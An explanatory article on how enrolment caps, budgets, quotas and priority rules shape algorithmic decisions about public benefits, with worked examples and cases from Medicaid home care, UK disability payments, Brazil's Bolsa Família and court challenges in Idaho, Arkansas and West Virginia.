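# How quotas, budgets and policy limits shape automated decisions about public benefits

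## What stands between an algorithm's output and a person's benefit?

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide who receives home care, cash payments, housing or support in finding work. The algorithm may be a questionnaire with points for each answer, a regression formula or a machine-learning model trained on past cases. Each turns facts about a person into a score, a rank or a class, and a paper form scored by adding up points raises most of the same questions as a neural network. Researchers often call the whole arrangement an automated decision system. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, use that name for everything from simple regression to generative models.

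The benefit an applicant receives depends on the algorithm's score, but also on how many places exist, how much money the legislature voted, how much time staff have and whom the rules put first. The *analytic pipeline* runs from the data the agency collects, through the model or scoring rules, to the score or class they produce. A *non-analytic constraint* is a limit, such as a quota, budget or policy rule, that shapes the decision but does not come from analysing the person's case. The pipeline is part of a wider *decision context*, which includes everything around the tool that affects the result, such as staff, incentives, waiting lists, appeals and *capacity*, the number or share of people a programme can serve.

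The literature has no settled name for these limits. Raji and colleagues write of "capacity constraints". Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, use "structural scarcity" for services where demand exceeds supply about tenfold, so that allocation becomes rationing. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, prefer "design parameters", which implies that somebody can change the limits. A parliament can add places to a programme, for example, although a caseworker cannot. In that paper, a planner chooses the data, the number of people served, the quality of the service and the goals before any targeting rule exists.

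Much research starts after the amount of resources has been set. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers and found that 76%, including all those on homelessness and welfare, studied how to do the most good for people, typically with a given stock of resources. Fewer studied how to deliver a required level of service with the fewest resources.

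### One application, step by step

Raji and colleagues describe the path from prediction to result as a chain. Data about a person, X, are used to compute a risk score, R. The agency turns the score into an assessment, Ŷ, often by comparing it with a cut-off t, so that Ŷ = 1 when R(X) > t. The assessment informs a decision, D, and the decision affects the outcome, Y. The score can affect the outcome only through this chain. Telling an official that someone's risk is 80% therefore helps only if the official then does something different.

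Suppose a woman of 78 applies for publicly funded home care. An assessor visits and records whether she can wash, dress and cook. Limits can affect even this step, through the assessor's workload. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes this problem in child welfare, where caseworkers complete an assessment called CANS on the mental-health needs of children in foster care. Doing it properly means interviewing several people. Fourteen of the study's 20 participants reported that, because of high caseloads, caseworkers could interview only the foster parents.

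A formula then converts the answers into a score or class, and someone has already decided what that score should measure. Many American localities rank homeless people for housing with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. It estimates the probability that a person will return to homelessness within two years without extra housing support. This measures need, and it can rank people differently from a measure of how much each would gain from housing. Raji and colleagues want agencies to make this choice openly instead of inheriting it from a ready-made tool. Money can also enter the formula, which is an issue with Australia's home-care tool, where an algorithm sets funding.

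The agency then sets a *cut-off*, the score above which it selects a person. It might set the cut-off at the level of frailty where living alone becomes unsafe, or it might rank all the applicants and select from the top until the places run out. Our applicant would see the same word, "ineligible" or "low priority", either way, but under ranking, a neighbour's application could change her result.

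An official then decides, and may be free to *override* the tool by replacing its result in an individual case, but policy can make that harder. Raji and colleagues cite HB 463, a Kentucky law for the criminal courts that requires judges to follow a risk score's recommendation or file a reason for departing from it. Workload also matters, because staff may learn to ignore a tool's flags if it flags many more people than they can help.

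After a favourable decision, the programme still has to release a place or money, which it may not have. The applicant then needs a care worker. *A Look at Waiting Lists for Medicaid Home- and Community-Based Services* (Burns, Wolk and O'Malley Watts, 2025) describes Americans who are enrolled in home-care programmes but whose local providers have no spare capacity, and others for whom caps on hours or dollars keep authorised care below what they need. Neither group is on a state's waiting list for a place, so a count of the list leaves them out.

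Finally, she can appeal. An appeal may correct a wrong score, but if no place is open, she may gain only a better position in the queue. Some rules provide a stronger remedy. Washington State can cap enrolment in a form of health coverage called medical care services, but under Washington State Legislature's *WAC 182-508-0150*, people who lost that coverage through the agency's own error are exempt from both the cap and the wait list.

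### Four kinds of constraint

The limits in this chain fall into four groups, by what sets them.

*Number of places.* Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for much home care through "waivers", programmes in which a state may limit enrolment. In 2025, 41 states kept waiting lists or something similar for home care. Burns and colleagues counted 607,000 people on them, and those who reached a service had waited 32 months on average. A *quota* is a narrower limit, a fixed number or share of places that an agency sets aside for a group, a region or a period.

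Limited funding can keep a person from receiving a benefit. Washington's rule, for example, makes enrolment in medical care services "subject to available funds". Places and money often move together, but they are separate limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid Section 1915(c) Home- and Community-Based Services Waivers* gives two reasons for waiting lists: the places in a waiver fill up, or the state legislature does not fund all the places that the federal government has approved.

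The CANS assessment also determines how much foster parents are paid. Caseworkers in the 2021 study routinely manipulated the scores to obtain higher payments, so anyone who later treated those scores as a record of children's mental health would have been misled.

When places run short, agencies need a policy on who comes first. Texas Health and Human Services enrols the people who have waited longest on its interest lists. The VI-SPDAT is used where the policy is to rank people by vulnerability. Both policies are choices about whom to favour, and data on applicants cannot show which is right.

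A limit can belong to two groups. Staff caseloads, for example, are indirectly a matter of money, and a regional quota expresses a policy priority as a number of places. Grouping the limits is still useful because they need different remedies. Hiring assessors would have helped with the missing CANS interviews but would not have changed the link between score and pay.

### Entitlements and capped programmes

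How visible a limit is depends largely on the legal form of the benefit. An *entitlement* is owed to everyone who meets the conditions, whatever the total cost. The *Government-Wide Inventory of Accounts with Mandatory Spending* (2023), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a similar definition in American budget law, under which the government must pay every person or unit of government that meets the criteria in the statute. A *capped programme* has a fixed budget or number of places, so eligible people may be refused or made to wait. The early-childhood association NAEYC notes that when a capped programme's funds run out, it cannot serve more people, even if the need exists.

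Medicaid home care has both forms. States may use waiting lists to ration waiver services, but not regular Medicaid services such as help with bathing or preparing meals. Over 80% of the people on the waiver lists qualify for regular services in the meantime, though perhaps for fewer hours and without specialised support such as adult day care. The lists also overstate need in one respect, since 325,000 of the 607,000 names come from six states that list people without checking anyone's eligibility.

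In a capped programme the limit is visible, as a number and a list of people who fall outside it. ADvancing States' *States’ Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending Ahead of H.R. 1 Effects*, a summary of a survey by the health-policy organisation KFF, reports that 44 of 50 responding states cap their home-care programmes, 37 through total enrolment and 15 through total spending, so eight do both. One argument for caps is that most Medicaid home care is optional for states, and a state that could not cap its programmes might choose not to offer round-the-clock support to anyone.

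An entitlement has no such number. Legislators who want to spend less must change the eligibility conditions or the benefit amounts, which is why GAO describes Congress as controlling this spending "indirectly". Congressional Research Service (2025) adds that such spending is harder to restrict, because the totals follow from criteria and formulas already in law and change with the economy and the population. Budget pressure therefore affects the assessment of eligibility and benefit amounts.

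In 2025, for example, the British government proposed a stricter test for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a cash benefit for the extra costs of disability or long-term illness. Eligibility depends on a points assessment. To get the daily living part, a claimant needs 8 points across a range of activities, or 12 for the higher rate, according to a briefing by the BMA, the doctors' association. The proposal would also have required at least 4 points in a single activity. Someone with 2 points in each of four activities qualifies under the existing rule but would have failed the new one with the same disability and the same score.

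The reason was partly financial, as ministers acknowledged. In *Welfare Reform*, a letter to members of parliament, the minister for disability, Timms (2025), justified the rule as focusing the benefit on people with a higher level of need in at least one area and keeping the system sustainable. According to the BMA briefing, about 800,000 people would have gone without the daily living payment in 2029/30. In *Changes to the Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill* (2025), the Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that the original version would save £4.5 billion. Restricting it to new claims cut that to £2.6 billion, and postponing it until after a review of the whole assessment left no savings to count.

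That review appeared on 24 November 2026 and found PIP no longer fit for purpose. The government has promised a response within weeks and a White Paper in the new year, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026) notes that the review would keep PIP open to every disabled person who meets the criteria. If ministers accept that, PIP will remain an entitlement, and any saving would again have to come from changing the criteria, the assessment or the rates.

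So a refusal can result from a budget limit without mentioning money. In the capped programme, the applicant is told that she qualifies but must wait, while in the entitlement she is told that she does not qualify.

### A worked example: 1,000 applicants and 50 places

In an invented example of a cap, a home-care scheme has 50 places for 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom are in high need. A tool ranks the applicants and the agency gives places to the top 50, of whom 30 turn out to be in high need.

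| | High need | Not high need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not selected | 170 | 780 | 950 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of selected people who are in the target group, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of the target group that the programme selects, here 30 of 200, or 15%. The tool's precision is respectable but its recall is poor. Both are about three times what a lottery would achieve, since 50 names drawn at random would include about 10 people in high need, for a precision of 20% and a recall of 5%.

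Now replace the tool with a perfect one. All 50 places go to people in high need, precision rises to 100%, and recall rises to 25%. It cannot go higher. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, state the general rule. Let α be capacity as a share of the population and β the share in the target group. When α is no larger than β, perfect prediction reaches a fraction α/β of the target group, here 5% divided by 20%. For an imperfect tool the ceiling shrinks in proportion to its precision:

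recall = precision × α/β = 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15

In the formula, precision depends largely on the analytic pipeline, although it also changes with the cut-off. The ratio α/β does not depend on the tool. The 170 people in high need who get no place are part of the scheme's *unmet need*, a term that also covers people who receive less than their assessment called for. Better prediction could remove only some of this unmet need.

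A scheme can also have more places than there are people in the target group. With 400 places, a perfect tool would reach all 200 people in high need, for a recall of 100%. The other 200 places would go to people outside that group, so precision could not exceed 50%. An evaluator who reported only precision would rate the larger scheme as worse, although it left nobody in high need without care.

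## How does a fixed number of places turn a score into a yes or no?

When an agency fills a fixed number of places from the top of a ranked list, the score of the last applicant admitted becomes the cut-off, so the agency does not have to decide how much need is enough.

Suppose the home-care scheme has 1,000 applicants and 50 places, and the woman of 78 scores 71 out of 100, which ranks her 64th. The 50th applicant scores 74, so the agency refuses the woman care. The next year, the same 1,000 people apply, and the tool, her frailty and everyone's scores are unchanged, but the scheme has 80 places. The 80th applicant scores 68, so the woman gets care.

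The cut-off t is the score that a share α of the applicants reach or exceed, where α is the number of places divided by the number of applicants. With 1,000 applicants, α is 5% for 50 places and 8% for 80. Changing the number of places can therefore change an applicant's result even if her score stays the same, and an auditor who checked only the analytic pipeline would not find the reason.

Other people's applications move the cut-off too. If 20 newcomers with more than 71 points apply in the 80-place year, she drops to 84th and loses her place. Governments can also move the cut-off by changing how many places they release, as Australia's government does in home care. Burns and colleagues report that the US state of Maryland added places to a programme for older adults and people with disabilities, and the waiting list shrank by more than 2,000 people.

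Tied scores can make it unclear who gets a place, especially when a questionnaire has few possible totals. Suppose a program has 50 places, 45 people score above 74, and 12 score exactly 74. Five places remain for those 12, so the agency needs another rule to choose among them, such as waiting time or a lottery. In a lottery, each would have a 5 in 12 chance, about 42%.

### Quotas create several cut-offs

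Suppose the agency now splits its 50 places equally between the north and south of its area. Of the 63 people who score above our applicant, 46 live in the north and 17 in the south. She would be 18th in line and get a place if she lives in the south, but 47th and not get one if she lives in the north. If the cut-off were 67 in the south and 78 in the north, a southerner with 67 points would receive care while a northerner with 77 would not.

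Quotas may also be set by population group rather than geography. Banerjee, Eichhorn and Kempe (2023), in *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas*, cite Singapore, where a 1989 policy limits how many public housing units each of three major ethnic groups may receive. American states set a separate number of home-care places for each programme, and each programme serves a particular population, so waiting times differ. Burns and colleagues found an average wait of 15 months in programmes for older adults and people with physical disabilities, compared with 63 months in programmes for people with autism.

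### Bolsa Família

Brazil's Bolsa Família, a monthly cash payment to poor families, applies regional priorities nationwide. In November 2026 it paid 19.1 million families about R$15 billion, according to PortalR3's *Caixa começa a pagar parcela do Bolsa Família de novembro* (2026). A family below the poverty line qualifies but is not automatically paid. Under the ministry of social development's ordinance on entry, MDS (2023), as amended to January 2026, admission also depends on the year's budget and the estimated number of poor families in each municipality.

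Each month the ministry decides how many new families the budget allows. Software then fills those places in a set order. Eight priority categories go first, among them Indigenous families, families with a member freed from slave-like labour and people living on the street. Next the software ranks municipalities by coverage, the number of families in the programme divided by the estimated number of poor families, and starts with the lowest. Within a municipality it sorts families by five criteria, using each one only to break ties on those before it. The criteria are, in order, a child under seven, a pregnant woman, a child aged seven to 17, lower income per head, and a longer wait. Since income comes fourth, a family with a toddler goes ahead of a childless couple, however much poorer the couple is.

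Two families have the same income and children of the same ages. One lives in a town where the programme covers 1,600 of an estimated 2,000 poor families, or 80%. The other lives in a town where it covers 950 of an estimated 1,000, or 95%. In a month when money is short, only the family in the 80% town may get in. The estimate matters as much as the family's own data here. If the 95% town really has 1,300 poor families, its true coverage is 73%, and its families should have been admitted first.

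People who live alone may also make up at most 16% of the beneficiary families in a municipality. According to the MDS operating calendar for 2026, a municipality at or above that share faces a restriction on new one-person households until the share falls. Jornal de Brasília's *Beneficiários unipessoais voltam a crescer no Bolsa Família perto da eleição* (2026) reports that specialists and officials began to watch this group after families split artificially around the 2022 elections. Families can receive more by splitting because the programme guarantees each family at least R$600.

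However, the cap has many exceptions. One covers anyone who has registered or updated their details through a home interview since July 2023. Since March 2025, most people living alone have needed such an interview to enter, so the cap now seems to have few people left to exclude, although it still appears in the calendar as a working limit.

Estimates of how many eligible families Bolsa Família leaves out vary widely. UOL's *Bolsa Família Faces Limited Budget, Leaves 750,000 People on Waiting List* (2025) put the waiting list at 750,000 people in October 2025. In May 2026 the national confederation of municipalities counted almost 2 million families, or about 3.2 million people, according to Correio Braziliense's *Fora, 2 milhões de famílias* (2026). The counts come from different bodies, which may define the queue differently, so they do not show that the queue more than doubled.

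The confederation blames a lack of money. It represents the mayors whose offices hear the complaints, so it has an interest in a high count. The ministry had not replied when the newspaper went to press. The programme's 2026 budget was R$157.5 billion, 0.97% less than in 2025. In *O impacto do aumento da fila do Bolsa-Família e dos Benefícios Sociais*, Faria also found that budget factors slowed the growth of social benefits in 2025, and expected a reversal in 2026. There are signs of a reversal in Secretaria Nacional de Renda de Cidadania's *LIVE Diálogos Bolsa Família* (2026), which records that 390,915 families entered the programme in June, in territories below their coverage target, while 144,000 left.

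Families still waiting may also be smaller than those being paid. The confederation's uncounted families average about 1.6 people each, whereas those paid in June averaged 2.6. A queue that puts children first and restricts people living alone would produce that difference, though other causes could as well.

### The order of filling places

An applicant may qualify for a reserved place and also rank high enough for an open one. Which of the two she takes depends on which kind the agency fills first.

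Suppose a scheme has six places, three reserved for a rural district and three open to everyone. Ten applicants are numbered from highest score to lowest, and numbers 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 live in the rural district. If the agency fills the reserved places first, they go to 2, 3 and 5, and the open places go to 1, 4 and 6. These are the six highest scorers, who would have won places without any reserve. If the agency fills the open places first, they go to 1, 2 and 3. The reserved places then go to 5, 8 and 9, and applicants 4 and 6 get no place.

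| Rule | Who gets a place | Rural winners |
|---|---|---|
| No reserved places | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 3 reserved, filled first | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 3 reserved, filled last | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 | 5 |
| 5 reserved, filled first | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 | 5 |
| 3 reserved, filled at the same time | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 4 |

In this example, moving the three reserved places from first to last has the same effect as raising their number to five. *Processing Reserves Simultaneously* (Delacrétaz, 2020) cites research on school seats by Dur, Kominers, Pathak and Sönmez (2018), which found that changing the order can matter about as much as the size of the quotas.

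In 1999 Boston reserved half the seats in each public school for children living within walking distance and left the other half open to all, as a compromise between neighbourhood schools and free choice. Because the city filled the walking-distance seats first, the reserve had almost no effect. When officials learned why, they dropped the system, largely because it was so hard for families to see how the order of filling seats mattered.

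American work visas are a larger example. The law reserves 20,000 of them for people with advanced degrees from American institutions, on top of 65,000 open to all qualified applicants. Arnosti's *Algorithms for Affirmative Action* describes how, under the same law, the immigration service filled the open visas first in 2005 and the reserved ones first for several years afterwards. In one of Arnosti's classroom exercises, people with advanced degrees get 33,300 visas if the reserved ones are filled first and 44,600 if the reserved ones are filled last. When the administration reversed the order in 2019, people with advanced degrees got several thousand more visas, as it had intended.

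Delacrétaz proposes filling all the places at once. An applicant who qualifies for both kinds of place is counted as taking half a place from each. In the example, applicants 2 and 3 are counted this way, which leaves one reserved place for applicant 8 and one open place for applicant 4. The rural district ends up with four places, midway between the two sequential results. The size of each quota then determines how much weight each group gets, and nobody has to understand how the order of filling places affects the result. This helps because, in experiments by Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, many people responded well to a change in quotas but ignored the order.

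Overlapping rules can have stranger effects in housing. Arnosti describes New York's procedure for affordable flats, where at least 7% had to go to applicants with disabilities, 50% to residents of the local district and 5% to city employees. A lottery ranked all applicants, and the developer considered one preference group after another. Each flat was also restricted to households of a certain size and income. Because most applicants had low incomes, local residents tended to take most of the low-income flats before other applicants were considered. Poor applicants from other districts therefore had very little chance of getting a flat, while the chances of better-off outsiders fell much less.

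In a small version of this problem, the developer's procedure gives flats to applicants 3, 4, 5 and 8. Arnosti shows that giving them to applicants 1, 3, 5 and 8 would have met the same quotas. Applicant 1, who has the best lottery number, goes without a flat even though no quota required it.

### Keeping all the rules at once

Banerjee and colleagues study when an agency can respect quotas, eligibility rules and priority orders together without wasting places. In their model, several funds each have a quota, a list of eligible people and a ranking of them. No fund may give a place to someone while a person it ranks higher has none.

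One of their examples has three funds with one place each and four applicants, a, b, c and d. The first fund can serve only c. The second prefers a to b. The third ranks b and c equally, above a and d. If the second fund takes a and the third takes c, each fund has followed its own rules, but the first has nobody left to serve and b goes without. If the third fund had taken b instead, the first could have taken c, and all three places would have been filled.

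When an agency knows all the applicants at the start, it can provably find an allocation that follows all the rules and wastes no places by solving a standard matching problem with suitably chosen weights. Every such allocation serves as many people as the agency could serve if it ignored the priorities.

Explaining the result to one person is harder. In the example with three funds, every allocation that keeps all the rules and wastes nothing serves a, b and c but not d. In other cases, several allocations meet these conditions but serve different people. An agency can efficiently check whether some valid allocation leaves out a given applicant, but checking whether one includes her is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. If she asks on appeal whether the rules could have been met with her on the list, the question may be very hard to answer.

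### Unequal results from accurate scores

A strict order can also produce large differences between social groups when the tool makes no mistakes. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, examine this with a mathematical model of two common designs. In the *hierarchical* design an agency ranks categories of people and serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next. In the category where the places run out, everybody has an equal chance. In the *weighted* design each category receives a fixed share of the places, so no category gets nothing. If category i has nᵢ people and weight wᵢ, and there are B places, each member's chance is

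Pᵢ = min(1, wᵢB / (nᵢ × the sum of all weights))

The paper then compares groups that cut across the categories, such as refugees and non-refugees. A group's *receipt rate* is the share of its members who can expect a place. The paper assumes that people in the same category have the same chance of a place, whatever their group, so any difference in receipt rates between groups comes from how their members are spread across the categories.

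In the home-care example, suppose a perfect tool puts 200 of the 1,000 applicants in the high-need category. These include 120 of the 400 applicants who live alone and 80 of the 600 who live with someone.

| Places and design | Live alone | Live with someone | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, hierarchical | 7.5% | 3.3% | 2.25 | 4.2 points |
| 200, hierarchical | 30.0% | 13.3% | 2.25 | 16.7 points |
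| 600, hierarchical | 65.0% | 56.7% | 1.15 | 8.3 points |
| 50, weighted 70:30 | 6.6% | 4.0% | 1.66 | 2.6 points |

The ratio is highest when the places run out within the top category. It falls as the money reaches lower categories, and it reaches 1 when everyone gets care. The gap in percentage points, by contrast, is small when almost nobody receives anything. Moon and Guha argue that officials who watch the gap may think the scheme acceptable, while applicants experience the ratio when they compare their own chances with other people's.

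The ratio between two groups' chances of being served can be extremely unstable when one group's rate is close to zero. If one group's rate is 40% and another's is 1%, the first is 40 times as likely to be served. Adding one percentage point to both rates cuts the ratio to about 20, although the gap is still 39 points. The ratio changes this much partly because it divides by a very small number, so both the ratio and the gap are needed to judge whether a budget change has transformed a group's prospects.

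The paper illustrates its model with Toronto's shelter figures from October 2024. Under a hierarchical design, which ranks families above single adults, housing 468 people, or 5% of the shelter population, means housing 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others, which the paper reports as a 26% advantage for refugees. That advantage falls to 13% under a weighted design that gives families 70% of the places, an arbitrary split. These figures are calculated from real population counts, not from observations of who received housing. The more severe inequality in the hierarchical design is between families and single adults, who get nothing until every family has a home.

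The paper shows that even an accurate and unbiased tool can produce different results across groups. Those differences are not necessarily unfair. In the home-care example, people living alone receive more places because more of them are in high need. The weighted design narrows the difference by giving 15 of the 50 places to people who are not in high need, and an agency that thinks places should go by need will reject it. The case for calling a difference unfair is stronger where the ranking reflects a judgement about who deserves help, as it may when families always come before single adults.

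### Why agencies use quotas and strict orders

Quotas let an agency pursue two aims without combining them in one score. Delacrétaz gives the example of scarce medical resources during an epidemic. Giving frontline health workers priority for everything could leave out the patients who most need treatment, whereas reserving part of the supply for the workers leaves the rest for patients in order of need. Quotas can also protect diversity, as in Chicago, where schools reserve 70% of their seats for students from specific neighbourhoods.

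Geographical rules have a similar defence. Without Bolsa Família's coverage ranking, families in municipalities with efficient registration offices could fill the monthly intake while families elsewhere waited. Caps also control costs, which is one reason American states limit home-care enrolment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The usual case for a strict order is that some people cannot wait. An emergency department has to treat a heart attack before a sprained wrist, and Moon and Guha accept that a lottery or first-come rule may be ethically or politically impossible when needs differ that much. A strict order is also easy to explain, because an agency with one list can tell a refused applicant that everyone it admitted ranked above her. Quotas make the explanation a little longer, but Arnosti describes a procedure that still provides one. The agency goes down the list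 and accepts each person unless adding them to those already accepted would make the quotas impossible to meet. A refusal then means that admitting the applicant would have broken a quota or displaced someone with higher priority.

Enforcing a strict priority order wastes places when people apply one at a time and need an answer at once. To ensure that no lower-priority person gets a place that a higher-priority person later needs, officials have to hold places back, and some will go unused. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the number of unused places grows in proportion to the number of applicants. If the agency accepts some breaches of the order, and knows roughly what kinds of people will apply and how often, it can keep the expected total of unused places and breaches below a fixed number, however many people apply.

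## How does a spending limit get built into an assessment tool?

An agency with a fixed budget can admit everyone who qualifies and use its assessment tool to adjust how much each person gets. The tool awards points or sorts people into classes, and the agency assigns an amount of money or a number of care hours to each point or class. If the agency sets those values so that the total fits its budget, the result looks like a measure of need but also reflects the spending limit.

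Suppose a home-care scheme has 500,000 to spend on 100 people, whose assessments add up to 1,000 points. Each point is worth 500, so the woman of 78, who has 12 points, gets 6,000. The next year the government cuts the budget by 10%. A point is now worth 450, and she gets 5,400. She is as frail as before, so a new assessment would still give her 12 points. But her letter gives 5,400 as the result of her assessment.

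If B is the budget, P the total number of points and pᵢ one person's points, that person receives pᵢ × B/P. Only pᵢ depends on their own case. Adding applicants lowers each existing recipient's payment, just as cutting the budget would. If ten people with ten points each join the scheme and the budget stays at 500,000, the value of a point drops from 500 to about 455.

A scoring mistake moves money between people instead of reducing everyone's payment, as the budget cut did. Suppose the assessor records 8 points for the woman instead of 12. The total is now 996 points, each point is worth about 502, and she gets 4,016 instead of 6,000. The other 99 people share the 1,984 she has lost. If she wins an appeal, the agency must either take the money back from the others or overspend.

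When an agency sorts people into classes, it also decides whose hours are cut in a shortage. The table shows two ways to cut total hours by 10% for 100 people in three classes.

| Class | People | Weekly hours each, before | Cut spread evenly | Cut from the heaviest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light need | 50 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Moderate need | 30 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Heavy need | 20 | 40 | 36 | 30.5 |
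| Total hours | | 1,900 | 1,710 | 1,710 |

Both versions cost the same and sort people in the same way.

A spending limit can also enter a tool through the data used to build it. Many tools are statistical formulas that analysts fit to past spending. If a programme could afford only 20,000 a year for people who needed care costing 30,000, a formula that predicts past spending perfectly will give the next such person 20,000. The formula carries the old shortage forward, even if nobody intended it.

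Three American states used tools like these to decide how much home care people received under Medicaid, and people who lost care sued all three. The court records show how much of each loss came from a bad formula and how much from spending limits.

### Idaho

Idaho gives each adult in its developmental disabilities programme a yearly budget that caps what the person can spend on care. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho described how the state's software calculated it. An assessor visited, filled in a form of about six pages and typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a sum called the "constant" and added or subtracted dollars for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving a total of $30,167.94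 before the remaining adjustments.

A spending limit can easily be built into the constant, because the constant doesn't depend on anyone's answers. Lowering it by $1,000 would save about $3.6 million a year across the programme's roughly 3,600 participants. According to Midpage (2015), a legal research service, Idaho changed the constant, the variables and their weights together in July 2011, and many people's budgets then fell. Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article for the news site The Verge, that some people lost as much as 42%. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

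The court found many flaws in the formula itself. The department began with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly erroneous. Others had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, or lacked assessment data, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. In the end the software could use 733 records. The court put the loss at 66%, which is roughly the share lost from the 2,200 records left after the first removal, but the loss from the original 3,512 was 79%. The region around Caldwell was also under-represented. The department replied that its final sample was still statistically significant, but the judge thought that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too.

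The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. When people could still ask an official to reconsider a budget, the official raised 62% of those reviewed. This shows that the tool often missed something a human reviewer could see, but not that most budgets were too low, because people who expected to gain were presumably the most likely to ask. The department had since abolished that review. Under a 2011 state law, officials could raise a budget on appeal only when a person's "health and safety" required it, and neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase.

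The department argued that the average participant did not use their whole authorised budget. The judge answered that hundreds of budgets could be inadequate even if the average was adequate.

It is unclear how much of this was about money. The court's criticisms concerned the tool's reliability, and one of the plaintiffs' lawyers told Courthouse News that he was uncertain whether the state had used the formula to cut the programme's costs. In Idaho, the evidence for a formula error is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a budget-driven cut.

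The judge ruled that the unreliable tool deprived people of benefits arbitrarily and so violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. An earlier injunction had already restored budgets to their levels before July 2011. The judge also ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. The department's manager said the department had always meant to test the tool but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

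An Idaho settlement added a written "health and safety" standard, clearer notices and a right to copy the assessor's scoring book, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The state later considered a replacement tool whose publisher kept the user's manual from Medicaid recipients. ACLU of Idaho reports that a magistrate judge ruled the state could not enforce that secrecy against recipients throughout the process.

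### Arkansas

Until the end of 2015, a nurse employed by Arkansas decided how many hours of help a disabled person received at home. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, to decide instead. Nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but the algorithm sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented many people in the programme in court, describes the change in *ARChoices*, its guide for them.

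Almost half of the people in the programme lost hours, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). Legal Aid cites a May 2016 state review that put the share at 47%, or about 4,000 people. The size of the cuts is less certain. Plaintiffs in a state lawsuit alleged an average loss of 43% of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Most of the roughly 100 people who came to Legal Aid had been receiving at least 40 hours a week and lost between 20% and 60% of them. People with large losses are the most likely to look for a lawyer, so neither figure describes the typical recipient. Officials said that a substantial share of people gained hours, but produced no data on the size of the gains or losses.

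The new table of hours suggests that the heaviest users lost the most. Its maximum was 81 hours a week, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for that. Two months later, only 158 people were in the group that received 46 hours, while one of the two older programmes had allowed up to 56.

Arkansas's software also contained at least one error. In a federal trial, it produced a different result for a client than the founder of the RUGs system did. Senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.

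It is impossible to check whether the budget determined the hours, because the department chose the number for each group itself and admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them. The hours may reflect what people in each group needed, what the programme could afford, or both. The state said it allocated hours this way for consistency. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that federal Medicaid officials approved the programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an "objective tool".

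The courts decided the lawsuits mostly on procedural grounds. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas rejected the claim that RUGs lacked ascertainable standards, but agreed with Ethel Jacobs that the state had not properly explained her cut. In a separate case, a state judge ruled in May 2018 that the department's public notice did not describe how much the new method would change. The judge barred the department from using RUGs to allocate hours for anyone until it adopted the rule properly.

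The department could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion because a federal official wrote that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department brought RUGs back through an emergency rule, and the judge held it in contempt. The state Supreme Court reversed the contempt order because the department had followed the procedure for emergency rules (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). Legislators reviewed the RUGs rule and let it through, although a subcommittee chairman said it was not the system they wanted.

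In January 2019 Arkansas switched to another algorithm, the Arkansas Independent Assessment, which places people in tiers. Three recipients who had each received 30 to 33 hours of care a week sued after the change, two because they had lost hours and the third because she had lost her care altogether. The department admitted that it had wrongly stopped or reduced their care while they appealed, and they had gone without the lost care for two to three months. In December 2022 the federal appeals court refused to dismiss the case. The tool still appears to be in use, since Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (2025) proposed revisions to the tool's manual from April 2026.

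### West Virginia

West Virginia is the clearest example of a budget's effect, because the state tightened the limit without changing the formula. Its programme for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities had 4,534 places and a waiting list of more than 1,100. A contractor, APS Healthcare, interviewed each member every year and used an algorithm to set a budget. The algorithm was based on a statistical analysis of the services similar members had used in 2010, so past spending determined what members could get in later years.

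For several years the algorithm's figure was a starting point, and APS routinely agreed when a member's care team asked for more. In September 2014 state officials discovered that the programme was exceeding its budget and that APS was approving these requests. They told APS to stop and took over the decisions. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia in *Michael T. v. Bowling*, 1,962 members received funding above the algorithm's figure in 2014 and 466 did in 2015, a fall of 76%.

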